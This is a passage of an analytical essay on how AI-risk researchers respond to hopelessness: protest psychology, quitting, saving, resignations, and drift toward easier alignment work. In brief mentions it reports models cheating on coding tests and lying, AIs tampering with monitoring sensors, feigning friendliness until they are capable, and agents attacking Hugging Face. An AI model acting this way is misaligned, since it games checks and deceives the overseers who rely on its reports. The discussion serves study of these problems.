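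The survey measured intentions by asking what people would do if someone they liked and respected requested it. This is a generous measure, since most people can imagine writing a letter in that situation. Even so, the four beliefs together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in intentions.

### The "nothing to lose" hypothesis

Some people who lose faith in ordinary campaigning may turn to methods that break the rules rather than do less. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, proposed that people are more open to violence and other rule-breaking when they feel that their group can't get what it wants. If permitted methods won't work, the group loses little by giving them up, while something more extreme might at least unsettle the situation, for instance by provoking the authorities into an overreaction that wins the group some sympathy.

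The phrase "nothing to lose" comes from earlier experiments that Scheepers and colleagues published in 2006. They found that low-status groups were more provocative towards a rival group when their status was fixed than when it might improve. Similarly, Wright and colleagues found in 1990 that people in a disadvantaged group were more likely to choose methods that broke the rules if the experimenters had closed off every way of moving into the advantaged group.

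Tausch and colleagues tested the idea outside the laboratory with three surveys. The first was an online survey of 332 students in the German state of Hessen in January 2008, during protests against tuition fees. The researchers asked whether students could stop the fees if they acted together, and how likely each respondent was to take part in actions ranging from signing a legal complaint to arson. All of these actions had already happened during the protests.

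In the second survey, 157 Muslim students at a university in India said whether they thought Muslims could improve their situation together, and whether they themselves sympathised with Muslim groups that used violence. In the third, 466 British Muslims recruited through Facebook answered questions about British foreign policy. The third survey also measured political efficacy, meaning how far people thought that voting mattered, the political system represented them and they could rely on the government to do the right thing.

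The coefficients below show how each type of action varied with people's belief that their group, or the political system, could get results. The sizes aren't comparable across rows because the surveys used different scales, some of which the researchers transformed.

| Survey | Type of action | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| German students | Taking part in ordinary protest | 0.36 | below 0.001 |
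| German students | Blocking roads and buildings, disrupting events | 0.12 | 0.079 |
| German students | Taking part in violence | −0.02 | 0.025 |
| Indian Muslim students | Supporting violence by Muslim groups | −0.16 | 0.196 |
| British Muslims | Taking part in ordinary protest | 0.16 | 0.050 |
| British Muslims | Supporting violence against military targets | −0.06 | 0.016 |
| British Muslims | Supporting violence against civilians | −0.01 | 0.619 |

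All four coefficients for violence are negative, as predicted, but only two are statistically significant. The German result is also fragile because almost every student said they were very unlikely to throw stones or set fires, so it depends on the few who answered differently. In the British survey, the questions about political efficacy were partly about trust in the government. People who distrust a government may sympathise with its enemies without having a view on whether protest works.

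The second row of the table shows that German students who thought that students could win were, if anything, more willing to block a road or a university building. Low confidence was associated only with violence, so these surveys don't support the idea that losing hope makes people readier to break rules of every kind. People seem to turn to civil disobedience more when they think they have a chance. Tausch and colleagues suspect that the blockades no longer seemed like breaking the rules because so many students had joined them.

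Contempt predicted openness to violence more consistently than low efficacy did. In all three surveys, people who felt more contempt were more open to violence, whereas anger was mainly linked to ordinary protest. The researchers' explanation is that angry people still want the other side to behave better, while contemptuous people have given up on it. They also suggest that contempt may develop after attempts to correct an injustice fail. If so, repeated defeats could make campaigners more open to violence by increasing their contempt for their opponents, even if their estimate of their chances of success has little direct effect.

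### Whether people think violence works

The 2011 surveys did not ask whether respondents thought violence would achieve anything. Saab, Spears and colleagues (2016) asked about this separately in *Predicting aggressive collective action*. In December 2010, a few days before Parliament voted on higher tuition fees, they surveyed British students and analysed the answers of 243 who didn't consider the changes fair. The students rated how effective peaceful methods such as petitions, demonstrations and walkouts would be at preventing the vote from passing. They also rated breaking into party offices, attacking the offices of parties or politicians, and throwing eggs or rotten fruit at politicians.

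Students' belief that aggression worked predicted their support for it far better than their confidence in peaceful protest did. Each additional point on a ten-point scale of perceived effectiveness went with 0.92 points more support on an eleven-point scale. Confidence in peaceful protest was not significantly related to support overall. Only among students who thought aggression was ineffective did those with less confidence in peaceful protest support aggression slightly more (a standardised coefficient of −0.10), as the "nothing to lose" hypothesis predicts. The result for willingness to take part in aggression was about the same size but not statistically significant.

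The students who thought aggression worked tended to support it whether or not they also believed in petitions, perhaps because they saw no need to choose. This doesn't fit the common idea, which Saab and colleagues had considered, that people turn to aggression only once peaceful methods seem useless. The researchers reported the same general pattern in a second study, which used interviews from August 2002 with 533 Palestinians about suicide bombings of Israeli civilians. That analysis also accounted for people's desire for revenge and whether they thought violence against civilians damaged support for their cause.

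The survey found a very strong link between thinking that aggression works and supporting it, but it can't show whether the belief came first. Someone who already likes the idea of throwing an egg at a minister has a motive to rate egg-throwing as effective.

Other researchers have had varied results:

- Van Zomeren and colleagues found in 2013 that people with less confidence in their group were more inclined towards aggressive action, as in the German survey.
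- Zaal and colleagues reported in 2012, partly from experiments, that people who thought mild protest was effective were generally less supportive of occupying buildings, vandalism and sabotage.
- Louis and colleagues surveyed protesters in 2015 and found that those who thought peaceful demonstrations could influence politicians were generally less supportive of violence.
- Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues found the opposite in 2021, when people who justified radical action after a court ruling had more confidence in their group.

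These studies modestly support the idea that losing faith in peaceful methods makes people somewhat more open to aggression. The experiments by Zaal and colleagues are especially useful because most of the other evidence is correlational. But the link is weak in the surveys that report its size, and confidence in one's group sometimes goes with more openness to aggression. People's views on whether aggression works seem to matter more, at least among the British students.

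For AI risk workers, this suggests that a high p(doom) is a poor guide to who might turn to violence. A pessimist who thinks that attacking a data centre would discredit the cause has a strong reason not to do it, even if she expects her policy papers to achieve little. A more worrying case would be someone with a moderate p(doom) who is convinced that sabotage works and despises the people who run the laboratories. A weak average effect is only partly reassuring, because a single person can carry out an attack, and surveys of a few hundred people can't rule out one unusual individual.

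### From the public to professionals

Apart from a few experiments, the evidence on hopelessness and protest comes from asking people about their beliefs and their intentions at the same time. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data from the 63 countries, identifies the same problem in research on climate action. Correlations can't establish what causes people to act. A student who already wants to throw stones may justify it by telling herself that petitions are useless. Activists may also be confident that campaigns work because they have taken part in one.

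Something else may also cause both the hopelessness and the behavior. A person who is depressed, or who has just lost a long fight with her university, may feel that nothing works and have no energy for meetings. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and political views, but not for every possible cause. Nearly all these studies also measured what people said they would do or approve of, rather than what they did. The tree-planting task is an exception, and there the gloomy message had opposite effects on what people said and how much work they did.

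Even a causal result from the public might not hold for people who do this work for a living. A member of the public is usually deciding whether to do anything at all, and acting takes only an evening or a stamp. A professional researcher has already decided to work on the problem, and her salary, colleagues and deadlines will keep her busy whatever she believes. Hopelessness may therefore affect which project she picks well before it affects how many hours she works, and a petition can't measure its effect on project choice. Professionals are also a selected group, since many who concluded that the work was pointless will have left or never applied.

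The phrase "nothing to lose" fits professionals badly too. A policy analyst who expects to fail still has access to officials and a reputation for honesty, and her colleagues rely on both. If she has even a small effect, it depends partly on these, and she would lose them by breaking the law. The students in Hessen risked arrest, but few of them had careers in opposing tuition fees that an arrest could damage.

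The causes also differ. The protesters in these studies belonged to groups with a grievance against somebody, while AI risk workers are trying to prevent an event that would also kill their opponents. Climate change happens gradually, so campaigners can lose one fight and still reduce the damage in the next. Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because it could happen suddenly and leave nobody in a position to try again. Anti-nuclear campaigners kept working under that threat for decades, but their persistence doesn't show what they expected or whether their expectations affected their choice of methods.

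None of the studies described here asked about AI, and none asked professionals which of several plans they had chosen, the question that matters most for strategy. A survey of AI risk workers could borrow from the British survey on tuition fees and ask respondents how well research, lobbying, public protest and sabotage would each work, and what they were working on. Repeating the questions a year later would help show whether people lose faith in a method before or after they abandon it.

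## Stopping work and enjoying the time left

Someone who thinks that nothing will prevent an AI catastrophe could quit work and spend the remaining years on family, travel or a novel. People who do this have little reason to announce it, so nobody knows how many there are. Other decisions are also easily mistaken for this one.

A researcher who takes three months off because she is exhausted, and plans to come back, has not disengaged from her goal. If she leaves an AI company for a government institute, she has changed jobs and may end up working harder. Some people even quit other commitments to do more. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described Joshua Clymer, who had taken a gap year from Columbia University and didn't expect to return. He was working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and wanted to help prevent a catastrophe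 while he still could.

Resigning in protest is an attempt to change the outcome. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and Jacob Coxon's in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic more quietly, about three months before publishing an open letter in November. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) says that one reason was that Zarkesh was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed. After leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, which suggests that Zarkesh had not given up.

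People can also disengage without resigning. A researcher who no longer believes in her work can keep drawing her salary, attending meetings and repeating last year's experiments with small changes. This may do more harm than quitting, because her employer can't give the job to someone who would make use of it. To tell whether she is tired or has disengaged, she could ask herself what she would do if she came across a promising idea.

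### The argument, premise by premise

The case for stopping goes roughly like this:

1. Success is very unlikely.
2. My effort barely changes that.
3. I have other things of value to do.
4. So I should do them.

The first premise can't justify stopping by itself, and the surgeon with the 5% patient shows that the second doesn't follow from it. A low chance of success makes the second premise only somewhat more likely, because the same improvement in the odds adds less probability when the chance is low.

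The second premise is probably true of nearly everyone. Suppose that a year of work by the field's roughly 1,100 people raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. The average worker then raises it by about 9 in a million. Even that small an increase saves about 73,000 lives in expectation, more than almost anyone saves in a career.

Whether that is a reason to carry on depends heavily on whose lives she counts. If her daughter would otherwise live another fifty years, a 9 in a million improvement gives her about four extra hours of expected life. A mother who cares only about her own family would do better to take one afternoon off than to work the whole year. But four hours for each of eight billion people adds up to more than three million years. So the argument for stopping is strong if she mainly wants time with the people she loves, but much weaker if she counts strangers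 equally.

The one percentage point is an invented number. If the field's real effect is a thousand times smaller, the average worker still saves about 70 lives a year, but if it is a million times smaller, she saves less than a tenth of a life, and nearly any useful job would do more good. Workers also differ in how much they contribute. A researcher whose employer can replace her with somebody almost as good does the cause little harm by leaving. Some safety work might even do harm, for instance by making a dangerous model easier to sell, in which case the world would be better off if the people doing it stopped.

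Some people distrust this kind of multiplication, since a large enough stake can make any effect look worthwhile. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 under the name Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens so many people that paying seems worthwhile, however implausible the threat. The objection is serious when the only support for a probability is that nobody can rule it out. It is weaker against a probability of 9 in a million, because people act on smaller chances when they fasten a seat belt for a short drive. An AI risk worker should still be able to describe how her work might help, because a large stake alone doesn't justify the work.

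The third premise is a real reason to stop work, even without the other two. A person may have a sick parent, small children, or a talent she has neglected for ten years. Nobody thinks a firefighter who retires at 55 has betrayed the people in next year's fires, and an AI risk worker doesn't owe the cause her whole life either. She can leave even if she believes the work is important and going well.

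Accepting that people may stop this work even when there is hope is fair to them, and it also helps them think honestly. If a tired researcher believes that only a hopeless situation could excuse her for leaving, she has a motive to find the situation hopeless. She will judge the evidence better if she already knows she may leave either way.

### Civilizational hospice

A 2021 forum comment makes a case for stopping that is hard to dismiss as selfish. The commenter supposes, for the sake of argument, that Yudkowsky is right and humanity is doomed barring a miracle, and proposes a "civilizational hospice". People who expect civilisation to end could stop trying to prevent it and make the remaining time as comfortable as possible for everyone else, as doctors do for a dying patient. They would move to causes that help people soon, such as preventing deaths from malaria. If all work to prevent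 extinction achieves nothing, preventing a few of those deaths is the most valuable thing a person can do this year.

The proposal avoids the usual objection that quitters abandon other people. It also replaces a goal the worker can't reach with one she can, and people who manage that kind of switch tend to report better wellbeing. The comment also contains the consoling thought that if humanity is doomed now, it always was, and that many people have expected the end of the world and still enjoyed their lives.

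But the analogy with medicine fails at the diagnosis. A doctor who gives a patient six months to live has seen or read about thousands of similar patients, while nobody has seen another civilisation build advanced AI. Treatment can also make a dying patient's last months worse, which is a strong reason to stop it. The burden of most AI safety research falls on the researchers, so stopping it spares the rest of humanity very little. (Halting AI development would burden other people too, since they would lose whatever benefits the technology might have brought them.) And a patient who unexpectedly improves can leave hospice, whereas a research field whose members had moved to other causes would take years to rebuild.

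Even if doom were certain, work that could delay it wouldn't be pointless. One extra day for eight billion people is about 22 million years of life. The commenter accepts this, and says hospice should become the focus once delay is no longer possible, and perhaps earlier. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible may therefore have good reason to work on slowing AI down instead of quitting.

Another part of the comment shows the danger of treating a forecast as a certainty. Partly as a joke, it suggests promoting other threats to civilisation because they might end it less horribly than an AI would. If there is any real chance of survival, anyone who did this would be helping to kill people who could have lived. Donating to a malaria charity, by contrast, does some good whether or not the forecast is right.

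### Yudkowsky's reasons for easing off

The first question in Yudkowsky's 2022 post is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he replies, and asks how that would increase the log odds of survival. But he then says that he is taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard, now that the chance of survival looks far lower. He had fought hardest when it seemed to be around 50%, and had knowingly burned himself out to some degree.

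The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If p is the chance of survival and L is the log odds (using natural logarithms), a small change in the log odds changes the probability at this rate:

dp/dL = p(1 − p)

The rate is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10%, and 0.0099 when p is 1%. An hour of work that shifts the log odds by a fixed small amount therefore raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. The gap was 17 times for a full doubling of the odds because doubling from 50% is a large enough step for the curve to start flattening. If a person can work at full effort for only a few years, she should choose years when the odds are close to even.

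But the formula only helps her decide how to spread her effort over time. It doesn't show whether the effort is worth making, which depends on the stake and on what else she could do. It also assumes that an hour of work shifts the log odds by the same amount whenever she does it, which could easily be false. A researcher in 2026 can study models that didn't exist in 2016, so her hour might shift the odds more even if the odds themselves have become worse. Or it might shift them less, if a few executives who won't read her paper now make the important decisions.

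Yudkowsky's reason for easing off also fits poorly with his unit of dignity, because doubling the odds of survival adds one bit whether the probability starts at 50% or at 1%. A person who cared only about dignity would have no reason to slow down as the odds worsened, because her next hour of work would gain as much dignity as before. Easing off makes sense only for someone who still cares about the probability of survival itself. Yudkowsky clearly does, since he says in the same answer that he won't pretend not to regret the planet's death.

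Another reason he gives is that he has already earned a lot of dignity and can be a little kind to himself. This reason isn't about log odds, since his past work doesn't change what his next hour would add. It is closer to the firefighter's reason for retiring, and is respectable on those terms. He also says that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity, so he isn't recommending that people stop.

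Someone who eases off because she thinks survival is unlikely should also consider how sure she is of that estimate. Suppose her best model gives a 0.1% chance of survival, but she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model is badly wrong and the real chance is 50%. Her work then achieves about 26 times as much in expectation as it would if she were certain of the 0.1%, and nearly all of that comes from the case in which the model is wrong. Yudkowsky might call one in ten far too generous, because he thinks surprises in this field make things harder more often than easier. If the chance that her model is wrong is only one in a hundred, her work still achieves about three and a half times as much in expectation as it would if she were certain.

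His change of units also has an emotional purpose. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary of the post, describes how people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working can end up doing nothing, instead of taking the best of their poor options. They either lie in bed depressed or spend a salary from a big technology company on short-term pleasures. The summary offers three ways out. They could change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that the chances are good, which would corrupt their other beliefs. Yudkowsky changes the goal from surviving, which either happens or doesn't, to improving the odds, which a person can do a little at a time.

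### Pensions, holidays and bucket lists

Spending money instead of saving it is a separate decision from stopping work, although newspapers often report them together. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* (2025) relayed an Atlantic report that Soares had stopped saving because "I just don't expect the world to be around." He is still working to prevent a catastrophe. International Business Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* calls his decision a personal risk assessment, not a prediction that savings will become worthless.

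Tangermann groups him with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who reportedly also expects humanity to be gone by the time he would retire. But in 2023 Hendrycks told Marketplace that he wasn't paying into his pension because he wanted money he could reach in an AI-enabled war or some other disaster, which suggests he thought he might live through one. Elon Musk recommends much the same behaviour out of optimism. He said in January, Mint reported, that AI and robots would make everyone so well off that retirement savings would be "irrelevant". Not saving for retirement is therefore very weak evidence that someone has lost hope.

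Some people spend more on enjoying themselves. Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, told Marketplace that they were taking an extra, very expensive holiday and weren't saving for their children's college. A forum commenter who expected advanced AI soon described continuing to save but spending more freely and throwing more parties, while also moving into AI work and donating only to efforts against extinction. By contrast, Henry, an AI researcher in Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, avoids romantic relationships and donates a significant part of his income to AI safety. He works at a safety-focused lab and puts the chance that AI becomes an existential threat within a few years at 50%. He is also building a shelter from cheap materials.

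Whether these choices are wise depends partly on what happens if the forecast is wrong.

| Choice | If the catastrophe comes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One expensive holiday | A good holiday | Slightly less money |
| Saving only in accounts one can reach early | Money to use in the meantime | Possibly a lost tax break |
| Paying nothing into a pension for ten years | More to spend or give away | A gap that is hard to fill later |
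| Spending all one's savings | A few richer years | Real hardship |
| Leaving research for good | More free time, and slightly worse odds for everyone | A career that may be hard to restart |

Whether to keep saving for a pension is the hardest of these decisions to settle. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $10,000 grows to about $43,000 in thirty years. For a saver who thinks she has a 40% chance of being alive to spend it, the expected value is about $17,000. On this simple measure, saving beats spending unless her chance is below roughly 23%. Most people would want to do better than break even, but they would also suffer more from being poor at 70 than from skipping a restaurant meal now. Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, so his own chance of being alive to spend the money could be above or below 23%. Americans who mainly want access to their money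 can often avoid the choice, because they can withdraw their contributions to a Roth retirement account at any time without a penalty.

Savings also help people work on AI risk. A researcher with two years' expenses saved can resign from a company she distrusts, or spend a year on an idea nobody will fund. If she spends the money on travel, she may have to keep her current job.

A bucket list is easier to defend than stopping work. If a worker who expects a catastrophe sees her friends more often and finally learns to sail, she will be glad she did whether or not the catastrophe happens, and she may be in a better state to work. The worrying items are those she would regret if she were still alive in 2050, which could include deciding against children solely because of a forecast or running up debts she expects never to repay.

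People who know they are dying don't always rush to spend. The finance writer Jonathan Clements learned in May 2024, at 61, that he had terminal cancer and perhaps a year to live. He writes in *19 Ways My Cancer Diagnosis Transformed My Finances and Mindset* (Clements, 2025) that he had no plans to retire, because he enjoyed writing and editing. He took a few special trips but refused to pay $5,000 to fly business class to Europe. He was unusually frugal, and he wanted to leave money to his family, a reason that wouldn't apply if they were all going to die too. But his prognosis was far more certain than any p(doom), and he still mostly wanted to keep doing what he'd been doing.

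### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned, saying that the world was in peril and that he hoped to study poetry. His letter to colleagues, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, suggests that his reasons were more complicated than giving up on the future and turning to something more pleasant.

He writes that he had achieved what he wanted at the company. In two years he had studied sycophancy (the tendency of AI models to flatter users), built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped put them into use. He had also written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. He seems to have kept working hard until he left. Agarwal (2026), in *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry*, notes that only a month earlier he had co-authored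 a paper that used 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model to study how people can become too dependent on AI.

He writes in his letter that the peril comes from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI is only one. He says that human wisdom must grow as fast as human power, "lest we face the consequences". He is warning about what could happen if people fail to change, and he doesn't say how likely they are to fail. He also says that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society. The resignation is therefore partly a protest, though he thanks his colleagues warmly and makes no specific accusation. He had written about this difficulty in more detail in internal documents that he isn't free to publish.

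Poetry is also a smaller part of Sharma's plans than the headlines suggested. He hoped to explore a poetry degree, write about the present situation, and do more coaching and community building. He thinks poetry and science both have something essential to contribute when people develop new technology, and he evidently thinks poetry could influence how people build AI. Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns* reports a separate post in which he said he would return to Britain and "become invisible for a period of time". In his newsletter, he described a period of silence to rest and reflect, and told readers they would hear from him soon.

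Sharma never says that disaster is unavoidable or that he has stopped looking for ways to prevent it, so the letter doesn't show hopelessness. It is consistent with rest, a career change and mild protest, and perhaps with some disengagement from technical safety research. A person can step back from a field without thinking its work futile. Willison (2026) quotes an open-source campaigner who was leaving the technology world for a life largely away from screens but still called all efforts against invasive technology worthwhile, even partly effective ones.

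A researcher who quits takes their skills with them, whether they leave in despair or in good spirits. In Sharma's case the loss may have been small, because he had already put his defences into use and Anthropic could appoint someone else to lead the team. But if he had stayed, he might have had a better idea than his successor will.

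## Moving to easier or more pleasant research

A researcher who has lost hope of preventing a catastrophe may keep working long hours in the same job but stop trying to solve the problem she came for, instead picking projects because they bring papers, praise or a sense of progress. She may not notice the change herself, and her colleagues are unlikely to, since she publishes more than she used to.

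Several prominent AI risk workers think much of their field has ended up doing easier or more pleasant research. Many of the people they criticise reply that it is sensible to start with easier problems.

### How a hard problem turns into an easier one

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an imaginary newcomer, Carol, who wants to work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. She soon notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. The cameras would show a normal room whatever was happening there, so checking the AI's answers against them would never reveal that the answers were false. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier.

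Wentworth thinks that Carol first flinches away from the hard problem and then finds reasons for doing so. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she never considers whether her work helps with the hard problem, because the people around her treat it as useful.

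Her written plans could then change a little at a time. Suppose that in her first grant application she promises to find a way to catch an AI that tampers with evidence, but plans to assume for the first six months that the sensors haven't been tampered with. Her method works well under that assumption, she publishes it, and other people start using her test. In her second application, she proposes to raise the score on that test and leaves tampering for a closing paragraph on future work. Each step is normal in science and she hasn't lied to anyone, but she has stopped working on tampering without ever deciding to give it up.

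Carol might work on the hard problem for a year and have nothing to show for it, while the easy one gives her a graph by Friday. The quick success may also do her good, as solvable problems did for discouraged people in laboratory studies. Career pressure also favors the easy problem. In a forum debate about attracting more people to safety research, one commenter said that a doctoral student in machine learning with no paper at a top conference by her second or third year may get a talk about her future. She needs a topic on which she can start from nothing and produce a paper in less than a year.

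Optimists can also drift toward easier or more pleasant research, but pessimism makes it more tempting. If Carol thinks nobody will solve the hard problem in time, she has little reason to put up with failing at it. Another commenter suspected that MIRI's public pessimism had this effect on a whole area of research. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling MIRI's was doomed.

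### The accusation

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky defended MIRI's unsuccessful years by asking whether it should instead have picked "easy irrelevant fake problems that we could make an illusion of progress on", so that nobody tried the real ones. The same year, Soares reviewed other people's research plans and concluded that the field was neglecting what he considers a hard part of alignment, which is that an AI's abilities may extend to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. He also said there was dignity in attacking other real problems, so he was criticising a gap in the field more than anyone's motives.

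Wentworth is harsher, comparing the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks this describes the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists. He links to earlier arguments for that claim but mostly takes it as given, and apologises for speculating about other people's thoughts.

Much of his explanation doesn't depend on anyone flinching. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue with each other so that a human judge can spot their errors. He produces something modest but tangible, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

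This process alone can fill a field with easy problems. Suppose fifty people start on hard problems and fifty on easy ones, and each year 60% of those still on hard problems leave them, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people are left on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones. Nobody in this example chose comfort over the goal, and Alice behaved admirably. So even if Wentworth is right about what the field works on, that is weak evidence about any particular person's motives.

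Two posts from November 2025 develop the accusation. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* draws on its author's decade or so of attempts to solve those problems. It warns that the most important questions tend to be hard to explain, and therefore attract less funding, mentorship and political influence. The author thinks it is fine for people to say they don't want to accept these disadvantages, but objects when they take a loosely related job and then convince themselves that they are working on the hard part.

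Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that easy work may even be harmful. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and politicians, who are unlikely to allow an AI's release until someone has fixed them. Fixing these problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for those that leaders don't understand. Dai would rather have researchers make obscure problems understandable, which he thinks is almost as good as solving them.

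Dai's argument against working on problems that everyone can see depends on leaders waiting to release AIs until those problems are solved, and one commenter doubted that they would wait. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders release AIs anyway, solving the problems won't do much to speed up the release, and Dai's case is much weaker.

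In 2026 a former OpenAI researcher argued more broadly on LessWrong that work done in the name of alignment had helped companies build their chatbots, and that researchers could justify nearly any project by imagining a future in which it helped. He included himself in this criticism, saying that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he had joined OpenAI. Another researcher agreed that such incentives gradually change what people believe, and thought intelligent people just produce cleverer justifications. But someone else replied that the community's valuable work outweighed the harm by a good margin.

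No published study seems to have measured how common this retreat is. A good study would ask researchers at the start of a project what they hoped to solve and what would make them stop, then compare their answers with what they did when the results came in. Counting papers by topic wouldn't be enough, because two people can choose the same topic for different reasons. Until someone runs such a study, claims about "most of the field" are impressions, even when they come from people who know the field well.

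### The case for tractable problems

One reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that much of what he attacks is correct prioritisation. Suppose a researcher has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem that would raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 percentage point, and a 50% chance of solving an easier one that would raise it by 0.01 points. The hard problem is worth twice as much in expectation. But if solving the easier one would add 0.03 points, the easier one is worth 1.5 times as much. Nobody can estimate these numbers to within a factor of three, so an honest researcher could reasonably choose either problem, and one who already wants to work on the easier problem can always find an estimate that favours it.

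Working on easier problems can also prepare researchers for harder ones. In a footnote, Dai attributes a version of this argument to Christiano, who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers may need the knowledge and skills gained from aligning today's systems before they can align systems far more capable than people. Dai replies that researchers should check whether the easier work really is a prerequisite, and whether they are ignoring still more obscure problems.

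Some critics accept that easier research could eventually help. A comment under *Abstract advice* compares the task to reaching the Moon from ancient Greece. Better ways of grinding stone wouldn't get anyone there, but they might eventually lead to telescopes and camera lenses, and mathematicians amusing themselves would eventually reach calculus. Another critic believed that the field as it was in 2024 would solve the real problems in the end by working on easy ones, but far too slowly.

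Part of the disagreement is about how much time researchers have. A researcher who expects to have fifty years has time to build tools first. If she expects only five, she has less reason to work on tools that will take decades to become useful. But five years may also be too short to solve the hard theoretical problem, in which case modestly improving the safety of the next few models could be the best use of her time.

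People also disagree about which problems are hard. Wentworth had complained that alignment researchers mostly look for clever ways to avoid doing hard things. A commenter under *Principles for Alignment Agency Projects* replied that if badly written goals could make an AI dangerous, helping people all over the world write better ones is itself a hard thing worth doing.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly changed direction. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of reverse-engineering neural networks was probably dead. In December 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was disappointed with progress on that work, including its own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, such as long chains of reasoning by models acting in complex environments. More capable models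 had also made it possible to study new questions by experiment.

The team admits that it is easy to do research without making real progress. To avoid this, it proposes picking a "North Star", a stepping stone towards a good outcome, and then a proxy task to test by experiment whether the work is getting closer to it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable review, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more it may drift from the goal it stands for. This happened to Carol's test. Still, Nanda's team said what it was dropping and why, which Carol never did. Its new problems are more tractable, but nothing in its explanation suggests that it gave up on the goal.

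### Enjoyment as a guide and as a warning

A researcher who enjoys her work will probably do more of it, and may persist through setbacks that would make an unhappy colleague leave the field. *Abstract advice* also warns against needless sacrifice, since people often force themselves through something when they could have been both happier and more productive. Another reviewer of Wentworth's post, who liked it, thought people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the whole problem.

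Researchers who follow their curiosity may even find things that planning would miss. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton couldn't have predicted the uses of mechanics before he had worked it out. This is a good reason to let some people explore, but it can't show that a particular person's exploring will lead anywhere. Newton and many other curious people of his time also spent years on alchemy.

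Theory is sometimes more pleasant than experimental work. A commenter who had moved away from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they behave, said that the theory was fun to speculate about, while running experiments involved much more drudgery. He also said he should have switched sooner. A theorist can go for years without learning that she is wrong, whereas an experimenter may find out within days. Someone who wants to feel that she is working on the real problem without risking a clear failure might therefore be more comfortable in theory.

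### Researchers who think the methods are working

Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic, thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he admits that some earlier models, trained heavily with reinforcement learning, showed worrying signs. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, such as compliance with their written specifications, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, similarly describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

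They all still want more work done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He says the risk depends greatly on how hard people try.

If Leike is right, the critics have misjudged which research would reduce the risk. If he is wrong, people who share his view and work on improving today's models are making a mistake, but they haven't retreated, because they chose that work to reduce the risk. Good behaviour in current models doesn't show who is right, because Yudkowsky would also predict some years of encouraging results. He expects training to produce an AI that appears friendly and stops being friendly once its abilities extend far beyond its training. Leike's post and the four graphs also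 date from before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Three tests, and two researchers who study lies

A researcher who wonders whether she has retreated could ask herself three things:

- Would she still choose this project if nobody praised it?
- Can she name a result that would make her drop it?
- Which step towards safety does it serve?

None of the tests is perfect. Most people want some recognition, and praise also helps researchers get funding, so for the first test it is fairer to ask whether she would choose the same project if every option brought equal praise. The second works best if she writes down her answer before starting, because almost any result can seem to justify one more experiment afterward. The third is unfair to someone doing basic research, who may not know where it leads, but she can say so instead of inventing a step.

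Imagine two researchers, Hana and Ruth, who both build lie detectors for language models. Their detectors use a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model believes what it is saying.

| Test | Hana | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| If every option brought equal praise | She would do something else | She would still build lie detectors |
| A result that would make her stop | She can't think of one, since any result would be interesting | Accuracy below 70% on models trained to fool the detector, after two serious attempts |
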